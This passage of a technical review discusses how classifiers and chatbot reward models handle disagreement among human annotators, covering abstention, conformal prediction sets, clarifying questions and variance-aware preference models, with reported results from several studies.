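*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) tries to catch such cases with a second model that estimates the human label distribution. The system answers only if the classifier's probabilities are close to that estimate. If the estimate were exact, a distance limit of 0.2 would make the system abstain on the slang and the jibe but answer on the joke, because the classifier and the readers are equally divided over the joke. The paper therefore also tries adding the classifier's entropy to the distance. With a limit of 0.5 on the sum, the system would abstain on all three.

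The classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on majority labels. For sentence pairs, the second model learned vote shares from ChaosNLI. The hate-speech posts had at most five votes each, so their estimate combined small networks, each trained to predict one prolific annotator's labels. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of items answered, where higher is better.

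| Test data | Confidence threshold | Crowd-Calibrator, best version |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as training | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| Hate speech, Davidson | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Hate speech, Founta | 0.770 | 0.791 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.570 | 0.726 |
| Sentence pairs, ChaosNLI | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| Sentence pairs, WANLI | 0.726 | 0.735 |

On ChaosNLI, the system could answer 35.6% of pairs at 90% accuracy, compared with 8.5% for the confidence threshold. Accuracy here means matching one label per item, so the scores show that estimating the votes helps to find mistakes, but not that the system holds back the items people dispute. Unlike the classifier, the second model had learned from contested pairs like those in the test. Another classifier trained on the majority labels of those training pairs might have caught many of the same mistakes, but the only comparison for this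 task was with plain confidence. For the three unfamiliar hate-speech sets, Khurana and colleagues reported whichever group of annotators gave the best results, which makes the method look better.

They also tried a confidence threshold on a classifier trained on soft labels, and it did slightly worse, at 0.918. This may be partly because they made the soft labels by applying softmax to the vote counts, which turns both a 3–2 vote and a single unopposed vote into 73/27.

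### Sets of possible diagnoses

A system can also return several labels instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction chooses how many, so that the set contains the right label at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%. For that rate and 99 calibration items, the method ranks the probabilities that the classifier gave to the items' recorded labels and uses the tenth lowest as the cutoff. For a new item, the set contains every label whose probability is at least the cutoff.

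Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee applies only to the kind of label used to set the cutoff. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, tested this on 1,949 cases of skin disease with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists ranked the conditions they found plausible in each case, and a formula turned their rankings into shares of support. When the cutoff was set using each case's best-supported condition, with a guarantee of 73%, the prediction sets covered only 62% of the dermatologists' support. In one case, the set left out melanoma, which the dermatologists had listed.

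The remedy is to draw ten labels per case at random from the shares and fit the cutoff to them. This raised coverage of the experts' support to 73% and the average set size from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The proof for several labels per case guarantees only 46% coverage, though the measured coverage was close to the target. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes another construction that restores the full guarantee.

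Both cutoffs apply to the same probabilities, so the remedy just uses a lower one for every patient. Keeping the original labels and promising a higher coverage rate would have produced the same sets. Like a temperature fitted to votes, the new cutoff doesn't help the classifier distinguish disputed cases from clear ones. The guarantee holds on average across patients, so a set may cover all the expert opinion on one patient and half of it on another.

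Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, used conformal scores to study content moderation. They ran four language models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters on four collections of online comments rated for hate, violence, offensiveness or acceptability. The models' uncertainty rose with disagreement among annotators. But when the models chose a rating that no annotator had given, the larger ones were more confident than the smaller ones, and a confidence threshold would let those answers through.

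Some of the model ratings that matched no annotator's are probably minority opinions. Three of the four datasets have fewer than six annotators per comment, too few to reliably include a rating that 10% of people would choose. The fourth averages 32 annotators per comment, and the models gave unmatched ratings least often there. Lai and colleagues conclude that model uncertainty doesn't fully mirror human uncertainty. That seems right, but their correlations cover only the comments where the model's rating matched no annotator's.

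### Asking a question

A clarifying question is worthwhile when the other person has information that the model lacks. Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, used CoDraw, a game in which a Teller describes a clip-art scene and a Drawer tries to recreate it. They measured how uncertain a small neural Drawer was about which pictures to place and about their size, orientation and position. They then checked whether that uncertainty predicted the turns on which human Drawers had asked a question.

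The model's uncertainty was only slightly better than random guessing at predicting when people would ask questions. Average precision, which is higher when the turns ranked likeliest to contain questions do contain them, was 0.188, compared with 0.142 for random guessing. People's questions were hard to predict. Of 2,274 opening instructions that mentioned a picture without its size, only about 6% led to a question about size, and even a network trained on people's questions reached only 0.35. Each instruction had just one human Drawer, so the data show whether that person chose to ask, but not how differently people would have drawn the scene.

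The next experiment let the program ask about sizes and gave it true answers.

| When the program asks | Sizes correct | Scene score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% | 3.31 |
| When the human Drawer asked about size | 77.3% | 3.31 |
| When a network trained on people's questions would ask | 80.1% | 3.34 |
| When its own uncertainty is high | 82.4% | 3.36 |
| When its own uncertainty is at least moderate | 87.3% | 3.40 |

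The method in the last row asked about 3.5 questions per game. The method in the row above asked about one, fewer than the roughly 1.5 available to the network that copied people, and still did better than that network. The Teller knows how big the tree is, so the program needs only an estimate of its own uncertainty, and a prediction of when people would ask is a poor substitute for that.

The spread of human opinion matters more when a request has several reasonable readings and the model is confident in one of them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One chatbot answered with a speech about being a database, and another produced a command prompt. If a model is certain of either reading, its own confidence gives it no reason to ask what the user meant, but a prediction that users would disagree does. Current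 evaluation can discourage such questions. On prompts with missing details, a language-model judge scored answers that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification 6.94.

### Training chatbots on split votes

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give each answer a score r, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high scores. The usual reward model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that

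P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 90% of people prefer A, the best score gap between A and B is 2.20. At 60% it is 0.41, and at 50% it is 0. The gap is therefore small both when people disagree about which answer is better and when the answers are equally good and everyone chooses at random. If the answers are equally good, the chatbot can give either one. But if half of users find A excellent and B useless, and the other half think the reverse, the chatbot should ask, adapt to the user or cover both.

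A small gap between two answers' scores can also have a large effect. The standard training objective rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the original chatbot, with weight β on the penalty. At the optimum, the odds of giving A instead of B are the original odds times e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. A 60/40 vote corresponds to a score gap of ln 1.5, so with β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A chatbot that originally gave the two answers equally often would then give the more popular one 98% of the time.

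Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on mixed preferences ranks answers by how often they beat a random alternative, which ignores how much people care. In their example, a college-advice chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most users are well off and prefer other content. If mentioning the grant helps 20% of users by 10 points each and hurts the other 80% by one point each, it raises the average by 1.2 points, even though 80% of users prefer the answer without it.

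Their alternative gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts choices by

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They trained it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. The share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The model had detected that something was missing. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores, instead of the mean, cut the rate at which it preferred unsafe answers to trick prompts from 30.5% to 20.3%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.4% to 66.4%.

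Siththaranjan and colleagues intend σ to represent hidden differences between raters, not a shortage of data. But the training penalty doesn't enforce this, so σ can also absorb the network's own errors, as Gaussian variance outputs for ratings do. Their test also mixed two sets of instructions, which is a cleaner split than ordinary disagreement between people.

Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary disagreement between annotators in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, mostly because of length, format, taste or vague prompts. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a sharply divided pair as more divided than one on which people agreed. Random ranking would score 0.5.

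| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, from choices alone | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength of preference | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for each rating from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

Training on every vote made the Bradley–Terry model less confident in general but did not teach it which pairs divide people. On MultiPref pairs where people agreed, its average probability for the answer it favored fell from 0.79 to 0.67. If the agreed pairs included ties, these may explain the scores below 0.5, since a tie also has a small gap.

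Ties and strength of preference help separate indifference from disagreement. Zhang and colleagues count a score difference below 0.5 as a tie and one of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. If two answers have equal means and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, half in each direction. Even so, the best model here gets about a third of comparisons wrong, which is consistent with the near-zero variance correlations of small networks trained on votes on HelpSteer2.

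### Can choices reveal a variance at all?

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that helps explain the weak results: multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Using one multiplier for every prompt only changes the units. But people compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own multiplier, and a larger standard deviation on one prompt than on another need not mean more disagreement.

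Fang and colleagues solve this by also labeling each answer as bad, normal or good, using two fixed thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 16%, its mean must be 0.5 and its standard deviation 0.5. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 1.

Those percentages have to come from different people judging the same answer. Fang and colleagues instead took one label per answer from another reward model or a language-model judge. A spread learned from such labels partly measures how hard that judge's score is to predict. On one benchmark, the labels raised the accuracy of a model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to as much as 82.1%, but much of that gain could come from imitating a stronger judge.

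*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Its model turns random noise into a score in several steps, and repeated runs give a spread of scores. The paper compares these scores with repeated human ratings of helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point. For helpfulness, the model's earth mover's distance from the human ratings was 0.804, compared with 1.030 for a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every answer. For correctness, that baseline had the lower Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.224 against 0.251.

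Another approach keeps several reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set of them jointly to the votes, so that when people split 60/40 on a pair of answers, about 60% of the functions should favor the first. The set had a lower squared error than the best possible single function that always picks a winner. That baseline is easy to beat because it is off by 0.4 on every 60/40 pair. Still, unlike a single score, the set can represent two camps.

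### Where confidence is enough

Defenders of using the model's confidence alone can reply that a system meant to find the correct answer doesn't need to predict how people would vote. Let L be the harm from a mistake and c the burden of a review, measured on the same scale. If reviewers are reliable, the system should send an item to one when (1 − confidence) × L is greater than c. If L is ten times c, that means sending every item with confidence below 0.9. If the political jibe in the first table were instead a blurred photograph of a truck, which 45% of people misread and the model recognized, sending it to a person would only make the result worse.

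The evidence supports this reply for tasks with a checkable answer. In the drawing game, the program performed best when it used its own uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues' reward model skipped the 30% of decisions it was most uncertain about, its accuracy at picking correct solutions rose from 50.8% to 57.0% in mathematics, but only from 69.4% to 70.4% on a set of programming problems. The reply also holds where people seldom disagree much, as on CIFAR-10, where Stutz and colleagues expect little difference between majority labels and expert votes.

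As with expected calibration error, the labels must record the correct answer, but those in the skin study recorded only doctors' opinions. The model must also be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong on the data being used. On ANLI, a set of especially hard sentence pairs, Khurana and colleagues found that their classifier tended to be more confident when it was wrong, so a threshold on that confidence would keep the wrong answers.

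Many requests to chatbots have a factual part and a part that depends on taste. Someone who asks for a program wants it to run, and tests can check the model's confidence that it will. But there is no correct answer to whether the explanation should take 50 words or 350. Disagreements over length contributed to 38% of the diverging preferences in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.
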